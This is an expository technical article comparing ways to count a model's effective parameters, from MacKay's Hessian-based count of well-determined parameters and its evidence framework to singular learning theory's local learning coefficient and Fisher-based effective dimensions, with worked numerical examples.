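# Hessian-based effective parameter counts and the local learning coefficient

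## Background: loss, curvature and the learning coefficient

An effective parameter count is an estimate of how many of a statistical model's parameters matter for its fit to data. The gap between this count and the total number of parameters is widest in neural networks, which often have many more parameters than training examples and still predict well. Two lines of work offer alternatives to the total. David MacKay, a physicist who brought Bayesian statistics to neural networks in the early 1990s, counted the directions in parameter space along which the training loss curves steeply. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s, uses the volume of parameter space that fits almost as well as the best setting, and how quickly that volume shrinks as the allowed difference in fit gets smaller.

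### Why the number of parameters misleads

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) uses the example of a model whose prediction depends on its parameters only through their sum to show how poorly a parameter count can describe a model's behaviour. Suppose the prediction for an input x is (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d)x. With d = 1,000, the model has a thousand parameters but can produce only straight lines through the origin. Adding 5 to w₁ and subtracting 5 from w₂ changes no prediction. A model with a single parameter, the slope, can produce the same set of predictions.

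Real networks contain less obvious versions of the same redundancy. In a simple example from *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. Engineers exploit this kind of redundancy when they prune a trained network or distil it into a smaller one. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) cites both practices as evidence that the information in a trained network is only loosely related to its size.

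The amount of data also limits how many parameters can be determined. For Bayesian linear regression with k parameters and n < k examples, Maddox and colleagues prove that the data leave the uncertainty unchanged in k − n directions, so n examples can determine at most n parameters, however many the model has. Parameter counts also fail to explain why large networks generalise. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network needs only 2n parameters, plus one for each input dimension, to fit any labelling of n points, even pure noise. A bound that depends only on the number of parameters is therefore the same for a network that has memorised noise and one of the same size that has learned something.

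These ideas predate the deep learning era. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby wrote in *Predictability, Complexity and Learning* (2001) that counting parameters "is not quite enough" to characterise a class of models, and named redundant description as one reason.

### Average loss, Hessian and Fisher matrix

A probabilistic model with parameters w assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each possible label y of an input x. Its average loss on n examples is the mean negative log-probability of the observed labels:

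L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

For regression with Gaussian noise, this loss is squared error up to constants, and for classification it is cross-entropy. The population loss L(w) averages over the true data distribution instead of the sample. Theorems mostly concern L, but for a real network we can only measure L_n. A minimum w₀ is a parameter setting with no lower loss nearby. There may be many minima, and in a neural network they usually form connected sets rather than isolated points.

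The Hessian at w₀ is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular principal directions, each with an eigenvalue h_i that gives the curvature along it. Writing u_i for the distance moved along direction i, the loss near the minimum is

L(w) ≈ L(w₀) + ½(h₁u₁² + h₂u₂² + … + h_d u_d²)

At a minimum, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, though some may be zero. Its rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. In the sum model, with inputs of mean square one and noise of variance one, every entry of the Hessian equals 1. One eigenvalue is then d, for the direction that increases all the weights equally, and the other d − 1 are zero. The rank is therefore 1, which makes sense because the model depends on the weights only through their sum.

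Many papers use the Fisher information matrix instead. It is the average outer product of the gradient of log p(y | x, w) with itself, where the gradient is with respect to the parameters and the average is over inputs and over labels sampled from the model at w, rather than the real labels. Because the labels come from the model, this matrix equals the average second derivative of the negative log-probability. If the model at w₀ matches the true distribution, its labels have the same statistics as the real ones, so the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of L there.

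Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, write the Hessian for the usual losses as the Fisher matrix plus a term that involves the model's residual errors, so the two matrices get closer as the fit improves and are equal when it is exact. They also note that much machine-learning work computes the outer product of gradients with the observed training labels and calls the result the "empirical Fisher", or simply the Fisher. That matrix is not a sampled estimate of the Fisher matrix, because its labels come from the data instead of the model's predictive distribution, and Kunstner and colleagues show that it need not carry useful information about curvature. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the version with model labels and observed inputs.

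### The free energy and the classical penalty

To turn curvature into a measure of complexity, both traditions use Bayesian statistics. A prior φ(w) is a probability density over parameters chosen before seeing data. The posterior reweights it by how well each setting fits, and is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)). The free energy is minus the logarithm of the total weight:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

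The integral, called the marginal likelihood or evidence, is the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, gives to the observed labels. A low free energy means that the model and prior together predicted the data well. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, notes that the expected increase in free energy from one more example equals the expected loss on that example when the prediction averages over the posterior. The expected growth of F_n with n therefore gives the learning curve.

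Suppose the loss has a single minimum and all its eigenvalues are positive. For large n the weight concentrates close to w₀, the quadratic approximation holds there, and the integral splits into d one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, each equal to √(2π/(n h_i)). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F_n ≈ nL_n(w₀) + (d/2) log n + ½ Σ log h_i + terms that do not grow with n

The part of the free energy that grows with n is nL_n(w₀) + (d/2) log n, known as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The second term comes from the volume of the plausible region. The data confine each parameter to a range of width about n^(−1/2), so the plausible region occupies a fraction of the prior of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that fraction is (d/2) log n. With a million examples, each parameter therefore adds about 6.9 units of free energy. The curvatures h_i enter only through the sum of log h_i,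 which does not depend on n.

The derivation fails if any h_i in that sum is zero, because its logarithm is then minus infinity and the corresponding Gaussian integral diverges. In the sum model with d = 1,000 and a million examples, the classical formula would give a complexity penalty of about 6,900, but the model effectively fits only one parameter and the correct penalty is about 6.9.

### Regular and singular models

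Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. The paper also calls a true distribution regular relative to a model if exactly one parameter setting is best and the Hessian there has no zero eigenvalue, and singular otherwise. The Gaussian calculation requires regularity in this second, narrower sense.

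Linear regression with independent inputs is regular. The sum model is singular, as are mixtures of Gaussians, hidden Markov models and, in general, models with layers or hidden variables. Neural networks are an extreme case. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward network of rectified linear units (units that pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise) has a zero eigenvalue at every nontrivial setting of the weights. One cause is that doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the function.

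Murfet and colleagues argue that it is a mathematical error to use the BIC as evidence against deep learning, because its penalty comes from an approximation that holds only for regular models. With d in the millions, that penalty is so large that the BIC would almost never select a deep network. The coefficient of log n must be different for these networks.

### The local learning coefficient

Volume supplies that coefficient. Draw a small ball around a minimum w₀, small enough that no point in it has lower loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose population loss is within ε of L(w₀). As ε goes to zero this volume follows the law

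V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, m is a positive integer called the multiplicity, and λ is a positive rational number. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, named the exponent λ at a given minimum the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Watanabe had defined the global version, over the whole parameter space, two decades earlier. Algebraic geometers know the same quantity as the real log canonical threshold, and the abbreviation RLCT is common in the literature. In many simple cases m = 1 and the logarithmic factor disappears.

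The standard example is the loss w₁² + w₂², which has its minimum at the origin. The points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so the exponent of ε is 1 and λ = 1. Making one direction a hundred times steeper, as in w₁² + 100w₂², squeezes the disc into an ellipse of area πε/10, which changes the constant c but leaves λ at 1. The exponent depends on which power the loss follows as it rises from the minimum, not on how steep the curve is.

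Two parameters therefore give λ = 1, which is half the parameter count. The factor of two arises because a tolerance of ε in a quadratic loss corresponds to a distance of √ε. For w² alone, the low-loss set is an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. Watanabe records that coefficients add when a loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, so each ordinary quadratic direction contributes ½ and d of them contribute d/2. The quantity comparable to a parameter count is therefore 2λ. For the sum model, the low-loss set near any minimum is a thin slab, bounded in one direction and free in all the others. Its thickness is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½ and 2λ = 1 for any d.

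A flat direction thus adds nothing to λ, a quadratic one adds a half, and a loss that rises more slowly than quadratically can produce values in between, so 2λ need not be a whole number. Murfet and colleagues acknowledge that this may be disconcerting but argue that 2λ is still the only geometrically meaningful count of effective parameters near a solution. Furman and Lau describe λ as a kind of fractional dimension and interpret it in terms of information: for small ε and m = 1, halving the permitted error requires λ more bits to specify the acceptable region. At the minimum of w₁² + w₂², λ = 1, so each halving requires one more bit.

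### The free energy of a singular model

The step from volume back to free energy is short. In the free-energy integral, a parameter whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n carries almost no weight, because of the factor exp(−nL_n(w)). What remains is roughly exp(−nL_n(w₀)) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1. Minus the logarithm of that product contains λ log n. The rigorous statement, due to Watanabe, is

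F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the classical formula. For a singular model that can represent the true distribution, λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller. In Bayesian prediction, the expected excess over the best possible loss is λ/n to leading order, so λ determines both the complexity penalty and the learning curve.

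The expansion can also be applied to the neighbourhood of a single minimum, which gives a complexity for that particular solution as well as for the whole model. Suppose two regions fit the truth equally well and have m = 1, but one has λ = 10 and the other has λ = 12. The posterior weight of the first region relative to the second then grows like n². The classical formula would give both regions the same coefficient, d/2.

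The theorem has conditions that neural networks can fail to meet. The loss must be an analytic function of the parameters (one that equals its own power series near each point), which rectified linear units violate. The variance of the log-likelihood ratio must also stay in proportion to its mean near the optimum. This holds automatically when the model can represent the truth exactly, but Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The local version also requires that no equally good point near w₀ have a smaller coefficient than w₀. The result describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas practitioners train networks by stochastic gradient descent, and Levine lists the relation between the two as an open problem.

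### Two replacements for d

MacKay's count, N_eff(z), weights each eigendirection of the Hessian by its curvature. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is well above a cut-off z, and hardly at all if it is well below. The learning coefficient depends on the exponent of the volume, not on the size of the curvatures. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) is one of the few papers to place MacKay's count, the Hessian rank and 2λ side by side. It also shows how badly the notation of the two literatures clashes, since it uses λ_i for an eigenvalue, λ(w) for a learning coefficient and γ for MacKay's count.

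From here on h_i always means a Hessian eigenvalue of the average loss, and λ always means the learning coefficient. A reader who turns to the originals should expect other conventions:

- Maddox and colleagues write λ_i for eigenvalues.
- *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) has θ for the eigenvalues and α for the cut-off.
- Lau and colleagues use γ for a setting of their estimator that has nothing to do with MacKay's γ.
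- Watanabe uses h_j for exponents that appear when he simplifies a singularity by a change of coordinates, not for curvatures.
- Kunstner and colleagues sum the loss over examples where others average it, which multiplies every eigenvalue by n. A cut-off has to be rescaled to match.

In the sum model, which has a thousand nominal parameters, MacKay's count is very nearly 1 for any cut-off well below the one large eigenvalue, and the rank and 2λ are both 1. The definitions don't guarantee this agreement, because MacKay's count depends on second derivatives and a chosen cut-off, while 2λ depends on volume in the limit as the tolerance goes to zero. When do the two counts agree, and when they differ, which better tracks the complexity of a trained network?

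## MacKay's count of well-determined parameters

MacKay's count came from the problem of choosing how strongly to penalise large weights when fitting a flexible model to noisy data. The penalty must be strong enough to keep the model from fitting the noise, but not so strong that it misses the signal. In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay chose the strength that makes the observed data most probable or, equivalently, minimises the free energy. The count is one side of the equation that this strength satisfies. He credited the framework to Stephen Gull and John Skilling, who had used it to reconstruct images, and he applied it to neural networks in a companion paper the same year.

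### From the prior to the posterior

The usual penalty, weight decay, adds (α/2)|w|² to the total loss nL_n(w). In Bayesian terms this amounts to a Gaussian prior on the weights:

φ(w) = (α/2π)^(d/2) exp(−α|w|²/2)

Here α is the precision of the prior, or one over its variance. Setting α = 100 expresses the belief that each weight probably lies within about 0.1 of zero. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−M(w)), where

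M(w) = nL_n(w) + (α/2)|w|²

Let ŵ be the weights that minimize M, which are the most probable weights. MacKay replaces M near ŵ with its second-order expansion. Along principal direction i, the data contribute a curvature of n·h_i and the prior contributes α, so the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(n·h_i + α) in that direction. The prior variance is 1/α. The expansion is exact for a model that is linear in its weights with Gaussian noise, but approximate for a neural network, where the h_i are the curvatures at ŵ.

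When n·h_i is much larger than α, the data almost entirely determine the weight along direction i, and when it is much smaller, the posterior is hardly narrower than the prior. In the linear case, the component of ŵ along direction i equals that of the unpenalised best fit multiplied by n·h_i/(n·h_i + α). Weight decay therefore barely changes the components along steep directions and shrinks those along shallow ones towards zero.

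### The evidence and the best prior precision

Integrating this Gaussian gives the log evidence, which is minus the free energy:

log evidence ≈ −nL_n(ŵ) − (α/2)|ŵ|² + (d/2) log α − ½ Σ log(n·h_i + α)

The first term measures the fit, and the second penalises moving the weights away from zero. The last is half the logarithm of the determinant of M's Hessian, because a determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. Combined with the third term, it becomes −½ Σ log(1 + n·h_i/α), which compares the width of the posterior with the width of the prior in each direction. MacKay, following Gull, calls everything except the fit the "Occam factor", since it penalises a model in proportion to how much the data narrow its range of plausible weights.

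A zero eigenvalue makes the classical formula diverge. Here the formula stays finite because the prior adds curvature in that direction, which then contributes log(1 + 0) = 0.

To find the best α, differentiate the log evidence with respect to α and set the result to zero. Changing α also moves ŵ, but M is flat at its own minimum, so the movement has no first-order effect on the first two terms. What remains is

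−½|ŵ|² + d/(2α) − ½ Σ 1/(n·h_i + α) = 0

Multiplying through by 2α and rearranging gives

α|ŵ|² = Σ n·h_i/(n·h_i + α)

The right-hand side is MacKay's "number of good parameter measurements". Dividing the top and bottom of each fraction by n gives N_eff(z), with cut-off z = α/n. Each fraction is the proportion by which the data reduce the prior variance in one direction. The left-hand side is the squared length of the fitted weights, measured in prior standard deviations. A weight drawn from the prior adds 1 to this squared length on average, so at the best α the fitted weights have the same squared length as N_eff weights drawn from the prior would have on average.

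The derivation holds the h_i fixed while α changes, which is exact only for linear models. In a network, changing α moves ŵ, which changes the curvature. MacKay notes the extra term this produces but leaves it out.

The condition leads directly to an update rule for α, and the same differentiation with respect to the noise variance σ² gives a second one:

α ← N_eff / |ŵ|²

σ² ← Σ (y_i − f(x_i, ŵ))² / (n − N_eff)

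Here f(x_i, ŵ) is the model's prediction for example i. The first rule estimates the variance of the weights, 1/α, as if N_eff of them had been sampled. The second resembles dividing by n − 1 when estimating a variance. Fitting a well-determined parameter absorbs about one unit of noise, so dividing by n would underestimate the noise. The classical divisor, n − d, would overcorrect because poorly determined parameters absorb almost none. In one of MacKay's examples, 60 basis functions interpolate 37 points, so n − d is −23 and dividing by it is meaningless, while n − N_eff stays positive.

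To apply the two rules, one trains the model at the current α and σ², computes the count, uses it to update α and σ², and trains again. When both conditions hold, the weight term α|ŵ|² and the scaled squared error sum to exactly n, which gives a quick check for convergence.

### A worked spectrum

Take a model with five parameters and Hessian eigenvalues 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, fitted to n = 50,000 examples with α = 100. The data curvatures n·h_i are then 500,000, 50,000, 5,000, 500 and 50, and the count is

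N_eff = 0.9998 + 0.9980 + 0.9804 + 0.8333 + 0.3333 ≈ 4.14

Three directions each count as almost one parameter. The shallowest has half as much curvature from the data as from the prior, so the data remove a third of its prior variance and it counts as a third of a parameter. The Occam penalty is spread much less evenly across directions. The term ½ log(1 + n·h_i/α) is 4.26 for the steepest direction and 0.20 for the shallowest, and the total over all five is 10.43. The two steepest directions each count as about one parameter, but the penalty is 1.15 larger for the steepest than for the second.

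With the eigenvalues and α held fixed, the count rises with the amount of data:

| Examples n | Cut-off z = α/n | N_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 2.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 4.14 |
| 500,000 | 0.0002 | 4.81 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.00002 | 4.98 |

The count depends on α and n only through the ratio α/n. Raising α from 100 to 1,000 at n = 50,000 has the same effect as cutting the data to 5,000 examples, and both give a count of 3.19. In the middle of the table, each tenfold increase in data adds about one parameter because the eigenvalues happen to be spaced by factors of ten. Once the cut-off falls below all the nonzero eigenvalues, the count levels off at the Hessian rank, 5.

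The value α = 100 satisfies MacKay's condition only if |ŵ|² = 4.14/100 = 0.0414. If the fitted weights instead had a squared length of 0.5, the update would lower α to 4.14/0.5 ≈ 8.3. This would raise the count to 4.84, and the next update would move α to about 9.7. If ŵ barely changes, α settles near 9.6 with a count of 4.82. MacKay puts the uncertainty in log α at roughly √(2/N_eff), or 0.64 here, so the data determine α to within a factor of about two.

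Many small eigenvalues can together raise the count substantially. Suppose the original example had 1,000 more directions with h_i = 0.00002. At a cut-off of 0.002, each would contribute 0.0099, so together they would add 9.9 and raise the count from 4.14 to about 14. In a large network, the count may therefore depend less on the few steep directions than on the number of shallow ones just below the cut-off.

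### Splines, images and Moody's formula

Statisticians who fit smoothing splines already had a similar quantity. Their fitted values are weighted sums of the observations, ŷ = Sy, and they use the trace of the matrix S as the degrees of freedom of the fit. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which is the amount a fitted value changes when its own observation increases by one unit. For ordinary regression on d independent inputs, the trace is d. With weight decay, it is Σ n·h_i/(n·h_i + α), the same as MacKay's count.

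Gull gave a Bayesian derivation of the formula in 1989, with an entropy in place of the squared weights. Gull and Skilling (1999), in *Quantified Maximum Entropy MemSys5 Users' Manual*, describe the image-reconstruction software that grew from this work. The software chooses α so that the amount of structure in the image, measured as its departure from a default image, equals the number of "good" measurements in the data. They also note that the evidence can have more than one peak in α, and that if the data agree well enough with the default, the best α is infinite and the count falls to zero.

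Neither of these derivations says anything about test error for a nonlinear model. Moody, in *The Effective Number of Parameters* (1992), supplied that connection. He treated the noise in the training labels as a small disturbance to a noise-free fit and worked out its effect to second order. For squared error, the result is approximately

expected test error ≈ expected training error + 2σ² p_eff/n

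where p_eff is Moody's effective number of parameters. With noise variance 1, 500 examples and p_eff = 2.20, the expected gap is 0.0088. Moody's test sets reuse the training inputs with fresh noise, so the formula leaves out the extra error a model makes at inputs it has not seen.

For a model that is linear in its weights, p_eff reduces to the same sum of fractions as MacKay's count. For a nonlinear model, it combines the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights with the inverse of the full Hessian of the penalised loss. Moody tested whether this difference matters in a small experiment. He generated training sets of 50 points from a sum of three sigmoid curves plus noise, fitted a model of the same form with weight decay, and averaged over ten training sets. He then calculated the effective number of parameters implied by the measured gap between training and test error. The full p_eff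 agreed with this number to within experimental error. The linearised version, which is the simple sum of fractions, agreed only when the weight decay was very strong.

### Evidence and test error in MacKay's experiments

MacKay's experiments tested the evidence, in which the count is only one ingredient. In *Bayesian Interpolation* he fitted polynomials, splines, radial basis functions (identical bumps at evenly spaced positions) and small neural networks to one-dimensional data. The evidence for Legendre polynomials fell once the degree passed its best value, but for radial basis functions it stayed level however many he added. This is because packing bumps of the same width more closely does not let the model make significantly new predictions.

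One data set came from a known function of the Hermite family. The three-coefficient Hermite model had a log evidence of 42.2, against 27.1 for the best rival, which makes it more than a million times as probable. On a spikier data set with 37 points, the evidence and the error on 90 test points ranked the spline models in similar orders. MacKay warned against relying on this agreement, because test error is noisy and measures only one fitted curve, whereas the evidence averages over all plausible ones. Two models with identical best fits have the same test error, but their evidence can differ if one allowed a wider range of possibilities to begin with.

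The reason he found most interesting was that all the models being compared might be poor, and this happened in his network experiments. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) trained networks to predict the two coordinates of a robot arm's hand from the arm's two joint angles. The arm segments had lengths 2.0 and 1.3, and the data included Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. He trained networks with one hidden layer on 200 examples, varying the number of hidden units and the starting weights, and compared the evidence for each solution with its error on held-out examples.

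With a single α for all the weights, the comparison failed for a group of networks that had low test error but also low evidence. The typical size of their weights differed greatly between the two layers, and one Gaussian width cannot describe both layers well. MacKay then gave the input weights, the hidden biases and the output layer separate values of α, and updated each value using that group's share of the count of well-determined parameters. The evidence and the test error then correlated well.

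MacKay regarded the failure as a success of the method, since it had exposed a bad assumption. He cited a precedent in image reconstruction, where Gull's rule for α had at first produced disappointing pictures, which led researchers to find better priors. The argument is reasonable, but it weakens the robot-arm result as support for the method, because MacKay changed the prior only after the test error revealed where the prediction failed. A disagreement between evidence and test error can always be blamed on the prior, so the framework needs predictions that succeed without such a repair. *Bayesian Backprop in Action* (1993) offers some independent support. In it, Thodberg applied the method to spectroscopy data at the Danish Meat Research Institute and found that the networks with the highest evidence generalised well.

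### Symmetries and the shape of the posterior

The Gaussian approximation describes one peak of the posterior. MacKay expected it to improve as data accumulate, by the central limit theorem, and he acknowledged that models with several maxima complicate the analysis. Neural networks always have several, because swapping two hidden units, or flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit, leaves the network's function unchanged. MacKay corrects for this by multiplying the evidence by the number of equivalent peaks. A network with one hidden layer of eight tanh units has 8! × 2⁸, or about 10 million, equivalent peaks, so the correction adds 16.1 to the log evidence. The correction matters when comparing networks of different sizes, but it leaves N_eff unchanged.

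Multiplying by the number of peaks works only for symmetries that produce separate copies of a solution. Under a continuous symmetry, such as rescaling the weights around a rectified linear unit, the equivalent solutions form a curve, so there are no separate peaks to count. The central limit theorem argument also assumes a regular model. In a singular model, the loss may still rise at fourth order along a direction of zero curvature. The data then constrain the weights along that direction, but it adds nothing to N_eff.

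*On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* (1992) criticized a different step, in which MacKay's procedure picks the single best α and then proceeds as if it had been known all along. A full Bayesian treatment averages over α. MacKay defended the shortcut as a good approximation when the evidence has a sharp peak in α and the posterior over weights changes little across that peak. The paper argued that one can do the calculation exactly, and that the evidence procedure's estimate of the most probable weights for a neural network is, "in toto, approximation error". It also rejected the claim that the evidence allows one to judge priors in light of the data. MacKay's reading of the robot-arm failure depends on that claim.

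### Gaussian evidence for large networks

The networks in *Bayesian Interpolation* had 19 and 25 parameters, few enough to compute every entry of the Hessian. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with 10¹² entries, and computing its exact determinant would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) points to a second obstacle, which is that the Hessian of a trained deep network generally has negative eigenvalues as well as positive ones, and a Gaussian cannot have a negative variance. A negative eigenvalue can also make a large negative contribution to the parameter count. With a cut-off of 0.002, an eigenvalue of −0.0019 would contribute −19 parameters.

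Most current work avoids negative eigenvalues by replacing the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights and the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs, but drops the second derivatives of the network. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) uses this matrix because the full Hessian is infeasible to compute, and notes its link to the Fisher matrix. The formula is otherwise still MacKay's. In *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, Pal and Rai (2026) write the log evidence with the same four terms and describe maximising it over α as a common way to set the prior without validation data, but they prove that the chosen α can depend on how the weights are scaled even when the function stays the same.

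The Gauss–Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it needs a further approximation to be manageable. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) compares several that are also used for neural networks, including keeping only the blocks along the diagonal, keeping only the diagonal entries, and treating only the last group of parameters as uncertain. The choice can greatly change the result. For the sum model with d = 1,000, n = 50,000 and α = 100, the full Hessian gives a count of 1 and an Occam penalty ½ Σ log(1 + n·h_i/α) of 6.6. Keeping only the diagonal replaces its one nonzero eigenvalue with a thousand eigenvalues of 1. This raises the penalty to 3,108 and the count to 998, close to the nominal parameter count that the method was supposed to replace.

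The same danger arises when the determinant comes from a posterior that treats the weights as independent. *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) uses such a posterior to compare network architectures, adding up the logarithms of the individual posterior variances. For a Gaussian posterior, the best-fitting independent approximation gives the diagonal result, which can only overstate the determinant. If larger architectures contain more redundancy, the error will affect them more than smaller ones.

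A random-sampling method keeps the correlations without storing the matrix. In *Estimating Hessian Log-Determinants without Forming the Hessian Matrix*, Zhang and Spall (2026) use the fact that the log-determinant of a matrix A equals the trace of its matrix logarithm. They draw random vectors v with entries of +1 and −1, for which the expected value of vᵀ(log A)v equals that trace. For each v, they multiply A by a short sequence of vectors to build a small matrix that approximates A in the directions explored, and they take the logarithm of the small matrix instead. They then average the results over several v to estimate the log-determinant. In an example with 3,002 parameters, the typical error was below 1%, and the method used 65% less peak GPU memory than a basic estimator of the full matrix. Zhang and Spall estimate the matrix-vector products from loss values alone, for use when derivatives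 are unavailable, but the method can also use exact products.

Estimating traces by sampling predates deep learning. The update rules for α and σ² require the trace of an inverse matrix but not the full inverse, and for large problems MacKay recommended estimating that trace with a statistical method that Skilling published in 1989.

MacKay's two-level procedure is also still in use. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) fits the weights in an inner loop and scores the regularisation strengths by their Gaussian evidence in an outer one, and the software library *laplax* (2025) includes the log evidence for model selection. However, the Gaussian has often described deep networks' posteriors poorly. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes it as known to cause severe underfitting, meaning that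 predictions from weights sampled from the Gaussian fit even the training data badly. The usual remedy is to replace the network with its linear approximation around ŵ when making predictions, which matches the assumption already built into the Gauss–Newton matrix. The evidence and the count then describe the linearised model rather than the network itself. This recent work mostly uses the evidence to set α or to compare models. Maddox and colleagues revived the count itself in 2020 as a measure of a deep network's complexity.

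## Later counts from Fisher and Hessian eigenvalues

MacKay's count is one of many ways to reduce a list of eigenvalues to a single number. Around the time that Maddox and colleagues revived it, other researchers derived alternatives from bounds on test error and from the geometry of the Fisher matrix. These counts can differ widely for the same network because they use different cut-offs and weight the directions below the cut-off differently.

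### A threshold from a bound on test error

The simplest alternative counts each direction as either one or zero. Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, count the Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold that comes from a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound involves two distributions over weights: a prior P, which does not depend on the training data, and a posterior Q, which may. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

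test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √[(KL(Q, P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

The error of Q is the average error of networks whose weights are sampled from Q. KL(Q, P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q moves away from P or becomes narrower. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a posterior that specifies many weights precisely.

Suppose that both distributions are Gaussian. The prior has its centre at the weights before training, w_init, and its precision in every direction is ε, which plays the role of MacKay's α. The posterior has its centre at the trained weights ŵ and variance v_i along direction i. Widening the posterior brings it closer to the prior but raises the average training loss by ½h_i v_i. If we leave out the square root and the log(n/δ) term to simplify the algebra, the best compromise minimises Σ ½h_i v_i + KL(Q, P)/(2(n −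 1)), which gives

v_i = 1/(2(n − 1)h_i + ε)

This is MacKay's posterior variance with 2(n − 1) in place of n. Substituting it back gives a total penalty of

[Σ log(1 + 2(n − 1)h_i/ε) + ε|ŵ − w_init|²] / (4(n − 1))

The sum of logarithms has the same form as MacKay's Occam penalty. The data and the prior contribute equally to a direction when h_i = ε/(2(n − 1)), and the count is the number of eigenvalues with |h_i| at least this large. For the example spectrum of 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with n = 50,000 and ε = 300, the threshold is 0.003 and the count is 4. Lowering ε to 30 would lower the threshold to 0.0003 and raise the count to 5.

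Each direction below the threshold still adds a little to the penalty. If each eigenvalue is e^(−κ) times the one before, the upper bound on their total contribution is 2/κ. In the example, κ is 2.3 (a tenfold drop per direction) and the bound is 0.9. If a tenfold drop took 1,000 directions, the bound would be about 870, so a count that ignores the small eigenvalues can leave out much of the penalty.

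Yang and colleagues obtained an error-rate bound of 0.32 for a two-layer network with 600 hidden units trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A bound that used the number of weights would have been vacuous. The network has about 0.8 million weights but a threshold count of about 2,500, or 0.3% of that number. The bound of 0.32 is still loose, since even a much smaller MNIST network in *Learning Capacity* misclassified only 2.4% of test examples.

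Yang and colleagues propose that the low count comes from the data. In typical classification datasets, the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix drop sharply at first and then spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over many orders of magnitude. The Hessian and Fisher matrices of networks trained on these inputs have the same pattern, which they call "sloppy". Networks trained on inputs without this pattern generalised poorly.

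The count still needs a value for ε. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) choose ε by numerically optimising the PAC-Bayes bound for each network, so two networks trained on equally many examples can have different thresholds. They also approximate the Hessian by a separate block for each layer, which discards any redundancy between layers. Their paper, *Learning Capacity*, compares the threshold count with a measure taken from learning curves.

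### Covering the parameter space with boxes

With n examples, two parameter settings can be distinguished only if they are at least about 1/√n apart, where the Fisher matrix measures distance. In *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension*, Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues (2020) estimate how many boxes of that size would cover the parameter space. The logarithm of this number divided by the logarithm of one over the box size gives a dimension, because making the boxes ten times smaller multiplies their number by 10^d in a d-dimensional space. A direction along which the space is shorter than one box adds almost nothing to the dimension.

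Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *The power of quantum neural networks*, modified this definition so that they could prove a generalisation bound. Their effective dimension is

d_eff = 2 log(average over w of √det(I + s F̂(w))) / log s, where s = cn/(2π log n)

The constant c is at most 1 (the papers write it γ). F̂ is the Fisher matrix rescaled so that its average eigenvalue over the parameter space is 1. If the matrix is the same everywhere and has rescaled eigenvalues f_i, the formula becomes

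d_eff = Σ log(1 + s f_i) / log s

Berezniuk and colleagues used a scale of n/2π, which is 7,958 at n = 50,000. Dividing this by log n reduces s to 735 at c = 1, so an eigenvalue must be about eleven times larger to pass the same cut-off.

As n grows, d_eff approaches the highest rank that the Fisher matrix reaches anywhere in the parameter space, though not always steadily, and the approach can be extremely slow. If the Fisher matrix is constant and has the example spectrum, d_eff is 2.91 at n = 50,000 and 3.58 at five million, where MacKay's count is already 4.98. For d_eff to reach 4.9, n would have to be about 10⁷⁰. Berezniuk and colleagues found the same slowness in simulations of a network with 55 parameters and attribute it to the wide spread of the eigenvalues.

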